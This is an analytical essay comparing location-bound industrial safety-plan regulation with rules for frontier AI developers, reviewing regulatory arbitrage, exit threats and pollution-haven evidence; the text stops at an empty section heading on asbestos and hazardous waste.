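# Fixed Industrial Sites, Mobile AI Development and Regulatory Arbitrage

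## What industrial safety-plan rules assume about place

Under safety-plan regulation, a company that runs a dangerous activity writes its own plan for managing the hazard, and a public authority reviews or enforces that plan. Refineries, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and offshore oil platforms all operate under rules of this kind. More recently, legislators have begun to require similar documents from companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A common objection is that an AI company, unlike a refinery, may be able to move elsewhere, and that if it stays, foreign competitors that face no such rules might overtake it.

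The objection rests as much on a claim about industry as on one about AI. The industrial claim is that safety plans work because plants stay in one place, so this section begins with what the industrial rules require and exactly what they apply to.

### How a safety plan works

Safety-plan rules require the operator of a chemical plant to show that its precautions are good enough. They leave much of the work of setting technical standards to the operator, who knows the process better than an inspector does, instead of having the government write standards for every tank and valve.

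The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) is a full example. Regulators call it Seveso III, after the Italian town near which a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. It applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above listed quantities, and a second, higher set of quantities separates "upper-tier" sites from "lower-tier" ones. Every operator must tell the authority what substances it holds, how much of each, and what lies around the site. It must also write a major-accident prevention policy that sets out its aims and its managers' responsibilities. An upper-tier operator must also demonstrate, in a safety report, that it has identified possible major accidents and taken the measures needed to prevent them, that the plant's design and maintenance are sufficiently safe, and that it has an on-site emergency plan.

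The operator must be able to show the authority "at any time" that it has taken all necessary measures. For a new site, the authority examines the safety report and sends back its conclusions before construction or operation begins. Inspections take place whether or not the operator has sent in its paperwork. Inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years, unless the authority has drawn up a different programme based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. Among other things, they check that the report matches the conditions they find. The operator must review the report at least every five years and after any major accident.

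To enforce these rules, member states must prohibit the use of a site, or part of one, if the operator's precautions are "seriously deficient". They may also do so if the operator has missed a deadline for submitting its documents. The operator can appeal the prohibition.

Britain put these duties into national law through the *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH). According to a guidance page of the same name from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, COMAH covers everything in Seveso III except land-use planning, which Britain handles through planning law. The operator of a new upper-tier site must receive the authority's conclusions on its safety report before it starts building, and again before it starts operating. Operators also pay for the authority's work, including the hours inspectors spend on their sites.

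### The regulated unit is a place

Seveso III applies to a company because it controls an "establishment", not because it is a chemical company. The European Union defines an establishment as "the whole location under the control of an operator" where dangerous substances are present in sufficient quantity, and COMAH has the same wording. The operator is the person who controls the establishment, so the law identifies the site first and then the company responsible for it. Transport between sites falls outside the directive, so a tonne of chlorine counts towards the threshold while it is in a storage tank but not after a train carries it off the site.

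Many of the duties would make little sense without a fixed location. The operator's notification must include the site's full address and describe its immediate surroundings. Authorities must identify "domino" groups, sites so close together that an accident at one could set off or worsen an accident at another. Planners must keep appropriate distances between hazardous sites and homes. Public authorities write a second emergency plan for the area outside the fence. In Britain, the local authority for the site's area writes it.

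The American counterpart is the Risk Management Program of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its rules, the *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994, kept current in the federal government's online code, the eCFR), apply to the owner or operator of a "stationary source". The term covers buildings, equipment and activities that belong to the same industrial group, are under common control, stand on "one or more contiguous properties" and could produce an accidental release. The definition again excludes transportation. The owner or operator must submit a risk management plan, and how much work the plan involves depends partly on geography. A process qualifies for the lightest set of duties only if its worst-case release would not reach the nearest place where members of the public might be. It must also have had no accident in the previous five years that caused off-site death,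 injury or environmental clean-up, and the operator must have coordinated emergency procedures with local responders.

In February 2026 the EPA, in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed changing its 2024 amendments to these American rules, including provisions on analysing safer technologies. In August the law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), still expected the final rule later that year. The definition of a stationary source given here was in force in June 2026.

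Nuclear law ties the duty to land even more tightly. Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, nobody in Britain may "use a site for the purpose of installing or operating" a nuclear reactor without a licence for that site, unless the reactor is part of a ship or other means of transport. According to *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for applicants, the licence goes to a named company for a "specific and defined site", and the company cannot transfer it. If the site changes hands or its boundary expands, the regulator has to grant a new licence and revoke the old one.

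The licence typically carries 36 standard conditions. Most set a goal and leave the company to work out how to meet it, as with a chemical safety report. The conditions also let the regulator set "hold points", stages the company may not pass without consent. The company's obligations continue after the reactor is switched off, and the licence can run through decommissioning and clean-up. To end its period of responsibility, the company must supply robust evidence that nothing on the site still poses a danger from ionising radiation.

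Offshore oil and gas is the least clear-cut case because some of the equipment floats. Britain's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* apply to installations in British territorial waters and on designated parts of the continental shelf. A "fixed installation" is one that "cannot be moved from place to place without major dismantling or modification". The operator of a production platform must send the authority a safety case, the offshore name for the plan, normally at least six months before operations begin, and may not operate until the authority has accepted it. Moving the platform later to work at a new location counts as a material change, so the operator needs the authority to accept a revised safety case.

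The European Union's *Directive 2013/30/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), the offshore directive behind the British regulations, defines acceptance narrowly, as a written statement that the operator's report would meet the legal requirements if the operator carried it out. The operator remains responsible for the hazard. The directive covers mobile drilling units only while they are "stationed" in offshore waters for drilling or related work, so even for mobile units the duty applies to equipment in a particular position. Rigs and ships that travel between countries raise separate problems, though.

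A jurisdictional hook is the fact that brings an activity under a law. For chemical plants, reactors and oil platforms, the hook is the presence of something hazardous at a location within the regulator's territory. It doesn't matter where the parent company has its headquarters or sells its products. A foreign owner of a British refinery owes the same safety report as a British owner.

### The vocabulary of AI development

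An AI model of the kind now at issue in legislation consists of a very large collection of numbers called model weights. To train a model, developers run enormous amounts of text, images or other data through a network of calculations, measure how far the output falls short of what they want, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. They then deploy the trained model, either by offering it to customers or by using it inside the company. The trained weights are computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

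Legislators have used compute, meaning the chips and running time that training and use require, as a rough measure of which models are powerful enough to deserve attention. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which the governor approved that September, is one example. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the law's definition of a frontier developer as an entity that has "trained or initiated the training" of a model using a very high amount of compute. The law firm ZwillGen gives the threshold as more than 10^26 operations, an operation being a single step of arithmetic. Reaching that number would take about 3,200 years on a chip that performed a million billion operations every second, or about four months on ten thousand such chips working together.

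A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California calls it a "frontier AI framework" and requires the largest frontier developers to publish one and update it every year. Some of the required contents resemble those of a chemical safety report. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists procedures for responding to critical safety incidents and internal governance to make sure that staff follow the framework. Other requirements have no close industrial equivalent. A developer has to describe how it protects unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer, and how it manages catastrophic risks from its own internal use of a model.

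SB 53 is milder than the industrial laws. An analysis by a California Assembly committee called its approach "very light-touch", with transparency as the main tool. The developer has to publish its framework, but it can start training without waiting for a regulator's conclusions, whereas the builder of a British chemical plant has to wait for them before starting construction. A Seveso establishment is defined as a location with a certain tonnage of dangerous material on it, while a frontier developer is defined as a company that has trained a model with a certain amount of compute, even if it did the training in Nevada or Norway.

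### The argument

The case for thinking that this difference weakens governments runs as follows.

1. An operator tied to a site can escape the rules that apply there only by closing.
2. That gives the regulator the power to insist on an adequate plan.
3. A frontier developer can carry on its work elsewhere.
4. Even if the developer stays, rivals outside the rules may overtake it, and legislators count that as a cost of regulating.

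Conclusion: a government that demands safety plans from AI developers bargains from a weaker position than one that demands them from industrial operators.

"Closing" in the first premise needs a fairly broad reading, because an operator can keep its plant open and still leave the Seveso regime by reducing its stock of dangerous substances below the threshold. It then gives up the activity that brought it under the rules. Selling the plant frees the seller, but the new owner takes on the same duties. Registering the company in another country changes nothing, since the duties fall on whoever controls the site.

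The second premise concerns the regulator's bargaining power as well as its legal authority. A regulator with the right to stop a plant may still hesitate to do so if the owner has an easy alternative. The premise is that an owner who has sunk a large sum into a plant it cannot move will normally prefer to improve an inadequate plan.

In the third premise, "carry on elsewhere" could mean several things. A company might move existing staff and operations out of a jurisdiction, and a statement that it will do so if a rule passes is an exit threat. It might instead leave everything where it is and build its next data center in another place, which is diversion. Both can be forms of regulatory arbitrage, the practice of arranging the place or legal form of an activity so that a weaker rule applies. In a market withdrawal, the company stops selling in a jurisdiction, or delays a product there,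 without moving any development. These choices have very different costs for the company, and evidence that firms often make one does not show that they could easily make another.

The fourth premise, the foreign-rival argument, does not depend on anyone moving. It combines a prediction about competition with a claim about how legislators behave, and either can be true without the other. Legislators may weaken a safety rule because they mistakenly believe it will give a foreign competitor the lead, or they may keep the rule even though it will, because they decide the added safety matters more.

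Each of the two AI premises would give the conclusion some support on its own. If developers were as tied to their sites as refineries are, the worry about rivals would remain, and if rivals were far behind, a developer might still be able to leave. The conclusion is that governments have less power to require safety plans from AI developers than from the owner of a reactor. Someone can accept this and still think that governments have ample power over AI developers.

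The industrial premises describe a regulator who is applying a law already in force, has an operator's plan to review, and could order the plant to stop. An AI developer can threaten to leave, or warn about foreign rivals, earlier, while legislators are still deciding whether to pass a law. Mobility could therefore weaken a safety-plan rule before any regulator has a plan to examine, by changing what legislators are willing to put in the rule.

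## Exit, sunk investment and bargaining power

A company can more easily weaken a safety rule by threatening to leave if leaving would cost it little. For a company that needs heavy equipment, the cost of leaving rises steeply once construction begins. Economists and political scientists worked out much of this reasoning in the 1970s and 1980s while studying oil and mining companies and their host governments.

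### Regulatory arbitrage and what people confuse with it

In finance, arbitrage means profiting from two different prices for the same thing. Regulatory arbitrage applies the idea to law. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes it as targeting the gap between what a transaction amounts to economically and how the law treats it.

*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of regulatory arbitrage. Jurisdictional arbitrage uses differences between the laws of two places. For instance, before stricter European privacy rules took effect in 2018, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Categorical arbitrage uses differences in how the law treats two similar activities, as when Uber organises its business so that its drivers do not count as employees. A chemical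 company that keeps its stock just below a Seveso threshold does something similar.

Debates about mobile industries often run together relocation, diversion, market withdrawal and the foreign-rival argument, which differ in what the company gives up.

A company that moves existing operations bears the full cost of the move, and the place it leaves loses jobs and tax revenue that officials can count.

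A company that diverts a new plant pays only the extra cost of using its next best site instead of its preferred one, so a much smaller saving can justify diversion than relocation. Diversion is also hard to detect, because the place that loses out never had the plant and companies choose sites for many reasons.

A company that withdraws from a market gives up its sales there and escapes only the rules that apply to selling. An oil company that stopped supplying petrol to British drivers would still have to give the authority a safety report for any refinery it ran in Britain.

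The foreign-rival argument involves no move at all, so a steelmaker with immovable furnaces can make it as easily as a software company can.

Pollman asks why companies don't engage in more regulatory arbitrage, given how much laws differ around the world. Part of the answer is that laws come in bundles, so a company that wants one country's lenient rule may have to accept that country's other laws. It could also end up further from the investors and skilled workers it needs. Executives have preferences about where to live, and aggressive avoidance can damage a company's public goodwill. Pollman cites the legal scholar Victor Fleischer for the basic test that the regulatory savings must outweigh the extra costs of the arrangement.

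### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon, who coordinated a Harvard research project on multinational companies, described how construction changes a negotiation. His idea, which became known as the obsolescing bargain, was originally about foreign companies extracting natural resources. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, by Eden, Lenway and Schuler, sets out the sequence.

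Before it invests, the company has more bargaining power than the host government. It can choose among several countries, and it may have technical skills that the host country lacks, so the government offers incentives to attract it. Once the company has built a mine or oilfield, it can no longer take its money elsewhere, and the government can treat the site as a hostage. Over the following years the government comes to think less of the deal, particularly if the project is far more profitable than expected and the profits go abroad. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden 2000), a review of Vernon's books, describes the host's attitude after entry as "What have you done for me lately?" Meanwhile, local firms learn the business and become possible replacements. The government then asks for more, from higher taxes up to ownership of the whole operation.

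This is a case of what economists call the hold-up problem. One party to a deal has to spend money on something that is worth little outside the deal, and the other party can then reopen the terms. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015), in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, model it as two rounds of bargaining, one before the investment and one after. In each round, the two sides share the gain from reaching an agreement, measured against what each would have if the talks failed.

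Suppose a company is negotiating with a government over a mine that costs $60 million to build and will bring in $100 million after running costs. Before construction, failed talks would leave both sides with nothing, so an even split of the $40 million net gain gives each $20 million. After construction, the company has already spent its $60 million, and the two sides are dividing the full $100 million. If the government could seize the mine and earn $40 million by running it alone, it will not settle for less than that. An even split of the other $60 million then gives the government $70 million and the company $30 million, half of what the company spent.

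A company that foresees this will not build the mine, so the government's power to reopen the deal can hurt the government too. Mining companies and host countries therefore often sign stability agreements, in which the government promises not to change the terms, typically for 20 to 60 years. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal note that mining companies have been exempt from environmental laws that host countries introduced later. An agreement that grants such an exemption restores the protection against new rules that the company lost by building the mine.

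Such promises do not always hold. Mongolia's 1997 mining law provided for stability agreements, but in 2006 the country introduced a windfall profits tax. Governments have also signed bilateral investment treaties, in which two states limit what each may do to the other's investors. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal judge these treaties more successful than stability agreements, but say the treaties have not prevented expropriations. Eden reports that in 1998 Vernon still thought the treaties promised little and were easy to breach.

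### How far the bargain still shifts

By the early 2000s, according to Eden and colleagues, most scholars of international business thought the model was no longer useful. Governments had largely stopped screening foreign investors and begun competing for them. Wint (2005), in *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced?*, cites a United Nations finding that 95 percent of changes to national investment policies between 1991 and 2002 made those policies more liberal. Wint also asks whether disputes might persist in some sectors, since a government that welcomes investors may still quarrel with them later.

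A second objection is that companies and governments deal with each other repeatedly. A company that keeps bringing new technology and investment gives the host a reason to treat its existing plants well. Allies can also protect a company. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had cultivated partners inside and outside the country, obtained nearly full compensation. Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, received nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies could not move the oilfields, but they defeated the government's National Energy Program with help from Washington and by moving drilling rigs out of the country and cancelling new investments.

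Sometimes bargaining power even shifted from the government to the companies. The Mexican government's position was strongest when foreign carmakers first wanted access to its market, and it weakened as they built ties with local suppliers and dealers.

The broadest test, Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power explained the outcomes fairly well, but it did not shift steadily towards governments as it had in the extractive industries. Governments could gain power where the technology was mature and the plant was not part of a global production network, but the companies' position might even improve with time if the technology kept changing.

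Kobrin's results do not rule out a strong effect at refineries. The study excluded petroleum companies and measured bargaining success by how much of the subsidiary the parent company owned, which is quite different from how strict a safety rule is. A refinery processes materials, as other manufacturing plants do, but its owner has sunk money in one place, much as a mine owner has.

The governments in these studies mostly wanted a larger share of the profits or of the company itself, while a safety regulator wants a better plan. But both have leverage because the owner would lose a great deal by walking away.

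### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for this kind of leverage. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) describes how discontented people can either complain while they stay (voice) or take their business elsewhere (exit). For a company, lobbying is voice, relocation is exit, and a threat to relocate combines the two.

Hirschman traces the political importance of movable property back to the eighteenth century. Adam Smith thought land easier to tax than money because people can hide how much money they have but not how much land, and because land cannot leave, whereas the owner of movable capital "is properly a citizen of the world". Smith and Montesquieu both welcomed the mobility of capital as a restraint on arbitrary rulers. Hirschman was less pleased with its modern form, because owners of capital also used the threat of flight to block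 reforms meant to curb the privileges of the rich. He thought large and powerful countries were less exposed, since owners there feel they have nowhere else to go and try to influence public opinion and policy instead.

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns these ideas into a game between a government and a citizen, which can also be a company. The government has taken something worth 1 from the company. The company gets 0 if it accepts the loss and E if it leaves. The government values the company's continued presence at L. The company can also protest, at some cost, and the government then decides whether to give back what it took.

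When both sides know all the values, the government gives way only if E is greater than 0 and L is greater than 1. That is, the company must prefer leaving to accepting the loss, and the government must value the company's presence more than what it took from the company. So if legislators care more about a safety rule than about keeping the company, the company cannot change the rule by threatening to leave, even if it can easily do so.

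In a longer version of the game, the government moves first and decides whether to take anything. If it knows both conditions hold, it takes nothing, and the company never has to protest. A count of public threats can therefore miss the companies with the most influence, because legislators may never have proposed the rules those companies would have opposed.

### When a threat to leave is credible

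For a company facing a safety rule, the condition E > 0 comes down to a comparison of costs. The company gains by moving only if:

*present value of compliance costs at home > cost of moving + profits lost during the move + present value of compliance costs at the destination*

Present value is the sum today that is worth the same as a stream of future payments. If a yearly cost continues indefinitely, its present value is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, which is the yearly return the company could earn on its money elsewhere. If the new location is permanently less profitable, the lost profit also belongs on the right-hand side. In *Think global, act local!*, a study of climate rules and mobile firms, Ahlvik and Liski (2019) include in relocation costs both the physical move and the lower profits expected at a less suitable location.

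In an illustrative example, a safety rule costs a refinery $50 million a year, and its owner uses a discount rate of 8 percent. The present value of the compliance costs is $50 million divided by 0.08, or $625 million. The refinery cost $8 billion to build, and the owner could sell it for $1 billion. An equivalent refinery abroad would cost another $8 billion, so moving would cost $7 billion after the sale. The owner therefore stays, even if the destination has no safety rules and the move would not interrupt production. Moving would break even only if the rule cost $560 million a year.

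Now suppose the owner has not yet built the refinery, and building it abroad would cost $300 million more than at home. With everything else unchanged, the owner now saves $325 million by going abroad.

| Illustrative figures, $ million | Refinery already built | Refinery not yet built |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of compliance at home | 625 | 625 |
| Extra cost of operating abroad | 7,000 | 300 |
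| Gain from going abroad | −6,375 | 325 |
| Owner's choice | Stays | Goes abroad |

The result for the unbuilt refinery is fairly sensitive to the rules abroad. If the foreign government also required precautions, at $30 million a year, their cost would have a present value of $375 million. Going abroad would then save only $250 million in compliance costs, less than the extra $300 million needed to build there, so the owner would build at home. The refinery that is already built would stay where it is in either case.

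A refinery becomes immobile when its owner builds it. The premise that an industrial operator can escape the rules only by closing is therefore true of existing plants, but not of a company choosing where to build its next one.

An industrial regulator's bargaining power also depends on how much the company has yet to spend. When the British authority first reviews the safety report for a new upper-tier site, the company may have paid for land and designs but has not yet spent the $8 billion, so the regulator's position is weaker than at any later review. It can weaken again when an old plant needs a major replacement or an expansion, because the owner can invest that money elsewhere, as the oil companies did in Canada.

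Sunk costs do not rule out closure either. If the owner sold the refinery for $1 billion and invested the money at 8 percent, it would earn $80 million a year. If the refinery makes $400 million a year before safety costs, the owner would do better to sell only if a rule cost more than $320 million a year. If it makes only $100 million, the owner would close it over a rule costing $50 million a year, because the remaining $50 million is less than the $80 million it could earn from the sale. The owner of a struggling refinery may therefore be telling the truth when it warns of closure, even though a threat to move the plant abroad would not be credible.

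### Why an empty threat can still work

Legislators seldom have all the figures in the example, so they can't easily tell which threats to take seriously. Ahlvik and Liski assume that each firm knows what compliance and relocation would cost it, while the government knows neither cost. They point out that a firm may be unsure of its own relocation costs but is better placed to estimate them than officials, who may not even know where it could go.

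Clark and colleagues show how this helps a company that could not leave. If the government cannot tell such a company from a mobile one, both can protest, and the government may give in to both. The payoffs in their game imply a threshold for giving in. Let L be the value to the government of the company's presence, and p the government's estimate of the probability that the company would leave. If the government gives in, it gets L. If it refuses, it keeps what it took, worth 1, and also keeps the company with probability 1 − p. Giving in is better when L > 1 + (1 − p)L, which simplifies to p > 1/L. A government that values a company's presence ten times as much as the rule will therefore give in once it thinks the chance of the company leaving is more than one in ten.

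Such threats can work even if legislators think they are probably bluffs, which may be why companies make them so readily. This also gives a company with no real exit a reason to hide that fact. Clark and colleagues advise actors in that position not to reveal it, but a company that builds an $8 billion refinery makes it plain.

One estimate of what this uncertainty can cost comes from European climate policy. The European Union makes industrial companies hold permits for their carbon emissions, and it planned to give free permits to industries that emit or trade a great deal, to discourage them from moving abroad. Martin, Muûls and colleagues estimated in *Industry compensation under relocation risk* that this would overcompensate companies by about €6.7 billion a year. A 2013 version of the study found that better targeting could cut the risk of job losses by more than half without raising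 the total compensation. Much of the money would therefore go to companies that needed less of it to stay, or none.

Ahlvik and Liski argue that the threat of relocation is a reason for stricter local rules on carbon emissions, even when a government cannot identify the mobile firms. Lowering the carbon price for everyone mainly helps firms that would rather pay than cut their emissions, and keeping those firms at home does not help the climate. Ahlvik and Liski propose combining a higher price with compensation for firms that can cut emissions cheaply, so that more of those firms stay. The government accepts that some of the others will leave. For five large European industries, they calculate that the best local carbon price is 21 to 31 percent higher than it would be if firms could not move.

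The argument depends on the harm being global. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory releases it, so a country is still harmed by the emissions of a firm that has left. The danger of an explosion at a refinery is mostly local. If the refinery moves abroad, its neighbours lose jobs but are no longer exposed to that danger, so a government that cares only about its own residents has less reason to pay the owner to stay.

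## Relocation of hazardous industry to weaker regimes

Hazardous industry sometimes moves to places with weaker rules. American asbestos textile makers opened mills in Mexico in the 1970s, and after 2009 Mexican plants took over some of the recycling of American car batteries. Industries with expensive plants responded much less to stricter rules, but their owners could still expand elsewhere.

Most of the evidence concerns pollution. For years the US government surveyed manufacturers about what they spent on controlling it, so economists could compare those costs with trade and investment.

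### The effect and the hypothesis

A pollution haven is a country whose weak environmental rules attract dirty industry. *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Taylor, 2004) separates two claims that people often confuse. The pollution haven effect is that when a country tightens its rules, it exports less of its dirty goods or imports more of them, at the margin. The pollution haven hypothesis is the much stronger claim that when trade barriers fall, dirty industry will shift from countries with strict rules to countries with weak ones.

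Taylor breaks the pollution haven hypothesis into a series of steps. A country's characteristics, including its wealth, determine how strict its rules are. Strict rules raise the cost of making dirty goods, and costs determine what the country exports and imports. Trade then changes pollution and incomes, which in turn affect the rules. The original model, which Taylor and Brian Copeland published in 1994 during the debate over free trade with Mexico, mostly assumed that countries differed only in their people's skills, and therefore in income and regulation, so nothing else could outweigh the rules. Real steelmakers also consider ore, electricity, wages and ports. Regulation can therefore affect trade without the hypothesis being true, although the hypothesis requires that effect to be strong.

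*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) found that between 1977 and 1986 the United States tended to import goods that were costly to make cleanly from Canada, a rich country with presumably strict rules, and cleaner goods from Mexico. If weak rules decided where dirty industry settled, the pattern should have been reversed. The likely reason is that Canada had natural resources and Mexico had cheap labour. Yet the sectors where American pollution-control costs rose fastest had the largest increases in net imports (imports minus exports) from both countries.

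### Why early studies found little

Until the late 1990s, most researchers found that environmental regulation had hardly any effect on where industry located. *Environmental Compliance Costs and Foreign Direct Investment Inflows to U.S. States* (Keller and Levinson, 1999) examined foreign investment between 1977 and 1994 and found that compliance costs slightly deterred investment in especially polluting industries, but had no large or widespread effect.

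The usual explanation was that controlling pollution costs too little to matter. A company will not move a factory to save 1 percent of its costs if wages or freight charges differ by much more. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) tested this against two other explanations, using data on 382 American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992. It measured how each industry's net imports changed as its pollution-control costs rose, after allowing for tariffs, lasting differences between industries and changes that affected all industries in a given year.

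Across all industries, a 20 percent rise in pollution-control costs was associated with a rise of less than 1 percent in net imports, too small to distinguish from chance. Most American trade, however, was with other rich countries, which had similar rules. In trade with countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, the increase in net imports was about five times as large and statistically significant.

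Ederington and colleagues then looked at three things that might keep an industry from moving. The first was the cost of transporting its products, which keeps cement works near their customers. The second was the cost of its plants, which is high for paperboard mills and low for book publishers. The third was the advantage firms get from clustering near others in the same trade, as carpet mills do. A 10 percent rise in pollution-control costs went with a 0.4 percent rise in net imports in an industry that was hard to move on all three measures, and a 3.2 percent rise in an easily moved one.

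Plant costs explained most of this difference. When the calculation included all three measures, neither transport nor clustering had a statistically significant effect. This fits the refinery example in the previous section.

The evidence gave less support to the explanation that pollution-control costs are too small to affect location. If that were right, industries with high pollution-control costs should have been the most sensitive to increases in them. They appeared to be less sensitive, but this result largely disappeared once Ederington and colleagues accounted for how hard the industries were to move. Dirty industries tend to have expensive plants that are hard to relocate. An average over all manufacturers combines them with mobile industries that have little pollution to control, so it can make regulation look almost irrelevant to location.

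Early studies may also have missed the effect because of how they measured regulation. Suppose the clean half of a sector spends 1 percent of its revenue on pollution control and the dirty half spends 5 percent, for an average of 3 percent. The government then tightens the rules, the dirty half moves abroad, and the clean half's spending rises to 1.5 percent. Imports have risen, but the share of revenue the sector spends on pollution control has halved, so a researcher might conclude that regulation had kept production at home.

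To avoid this problem, Levinson and Taylor predicted each sector's costs from conditions in the states where it was concentrated, such as income growth and the presence of other polluting industries. Their estimates roughly doubled for Mexico and rose by about half for Canada.

| Average American manufacturing sector, 1977–1986 | Trade with Mexico | Trade with Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in net imports for each 1% rise in pollution-control costs | 0.4% | 0.6% |
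| Rise in yearly net imports due to higher pollution-control costs | $14 million | $79 million |
| Growth in yearly imports and exports combined | $154 million | $601 million |

Pollution costs therefore account for roughly a tenth of the growth in trade. The share may have been larger in the 20 sectors whose costs rose most, which included oil refining and industrial organic chemicals. For these sectors, a simpler version of the calculation gives an extra $302 million a year in net imports from Canada, about half as much as the growth in two-way trade. Levinson and Taylor warn that an average response may be inaccurate for such extreme cases.

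### Stricter air rules in American counties

American air-pollution law has treated neighbouring places differently, so researchers can study its effects on individual plants, which trade figures do not show. Under amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1970 and 1977, the federal government set limits for several pollutants. Where the air exceeded a limit, companies that made large investments had to install the most effective control equipment. After 1977 they also had to offset any new emissions with cuts at other sources nearby. Where the air was clean enough, companies could use cheaper equipment, and existing plants faced little regulation.

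Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, used 1.75 million plant records from 1967 to 1987 to compare polluting plants in counties that exceeded a pollution limit with polluting plants in counties that met it. Clean plants in the same counties served as a check, since a local recession would hurt them but the rules would not. Over 15 years, the counties that exceeded the limit lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others, along with $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output. The central jobs estimate equals 3.4 percent of American manufacturing employment, but its range of uncertainty is wide, from about 118,000 to 1,065,000 jobs.

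The figure of 590,000 jobs measures a gap between failing and passing counties, not the number of jobs that went abroad. If a plant with 100 workers moves from a failing county to a passing one, the first county loses 100 jobs and the second gains 100, so the gap widens by 200 although the country has lost none. Greenstone could not tell how much work moved overseas and how much moved within the country. Plants that stayed open throughout also grew more slowly under the stricter rules, so the loss did not come only from plants closing and opening. This slower growth is what one would expect if owners kept their factories but expanded less there.

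Two recent studies revise these findings. Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, point out that until 1978 the government judged compliance over regions containing many counties, whereas earlier researchers had worked out each county's status from its own air monitors. Using the official designations, they found a similar loss of about 500,000 jobs, but all of it between 1978 and 1988, with no significant effect before then. In the late 1970s the law became much tougher on new and expanding plants, and the areas under strict rules became smaller. For soot and dust, the number of counties under the stricter designation fell from 2,069 in 1972, two-thirds of the total, to 433 in 1978, so a company looking for a more lenient county had far more choice.

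Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, followed plants for longer. Over twenty years, employment at regulated plants fell by 26 percent and sales by 30 percent compared with unregulated plants. The gap grew over time, partly because companies closed plants and partly because the law made major expansions difficult. Companies that owned several plants increased production at those outside the regulated areas. Using a model of the whole industry, Curtis and colleagues calculate that about 60 percent of the relative fall in employment came from contraction in the regulated places and about 40 percent from growth elsewhere.

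Forty percent is a lot of displacement, but these companies could move work between sites in the same country, with the same currency and no customs border. Curtis and colleagues suggest that their figures may be an upper limit for displacement between countries. Even with this displacement, the law still saves about 10,500 lives a year in their model, while raising prices in the regulated industries by about 2 percent.

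Their results also help explain how an industry can relocate when its plants can't be moved. An owner can gradually run down an old plant while increasing production at another it already owns. This takes years, so a study that ends soon after a rule comes into force will miss much of the shift.

### Investment and work that went abroad

*U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2006) examined whether the same air rules led American companies to expand overseas through foreign direct investment (FDI), the ownership of businesses abroad. It used confidential government data on American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. For each company and industry, it measured how many of the company's American plants were subject to the stricter rules and whether the company's foreign production grew.

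Hanna estimates that the rules led the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. Many of these companies had much larger operations at home, however, and the extra foreign assets equaled only about 0.6 percent of what multinationals owned in polluting industries in the United States. The increase supports the pollution haven effect, but it was not concentrated in developing countries, where environmental laws are usually weaker, which counts against the pollution haven hypothesis. Hanna regards the estimates as a minimum for the effect of a uniform national rule, because some companies could avoid the stricter rules by moving within the United States.

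A newer study, *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments* (Chiappini and Gerard, 2025), finds a larger effect. It compared investment in 111 countries between 2001 and 2018, and scored each country on its climate laws, the environmental treaties it had joined and how its greenhouse gas emissions compared with what its mix of industries would predict. A country whose score was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between countries, received 22.3 percent less foreign investment. The relationship was strongest in emerging economies.

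This figure is less informative about hazardous plants than Hanna's because it covers all foreign investment, including banks and insurers, and most of the score concerns climate policy. Chiappini and Gerard also acknowledge that companies may react to rules across a whole region, in which case the result would show a correlation without proving that one country's rules drove investors away.

The clearest case of a hazardous industry shifting to a poorer country is a narrow one, the recycling of lead car batteries. Recyclers break the batteries open and melt the lead, and lead dust damages children's brains. In 2009 the United States began applying a limit on airborne lead that was a tenth of the old one. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) found that airborne lead fell sharply near the affected American plants, most of which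 recycled batteries. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, and production at Mexican recycling plants grew relative to comparable industries.

The harm moved to Mexico along with the work. Tanaka and colleagues compared babies born within two miles of the Mexican plants with less exposed babies born slightly farther away in similar places, and found that birth outcomes worsened close to the plants. *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* (2021), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes an increase in babies with low birthweight.

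According to a project page by Tanaka and colleagues, there had previously been little evidence of a shift like this from a rich country to a poor one. Batteries were probably a favourable case, because they could travel by lorry to a neighbouring country that already had recycling plants. An American recycler's furnace was as fixed as any refinery, but it could still lose work when batteries were sent abroad.

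### Asbestos and hazardous waste

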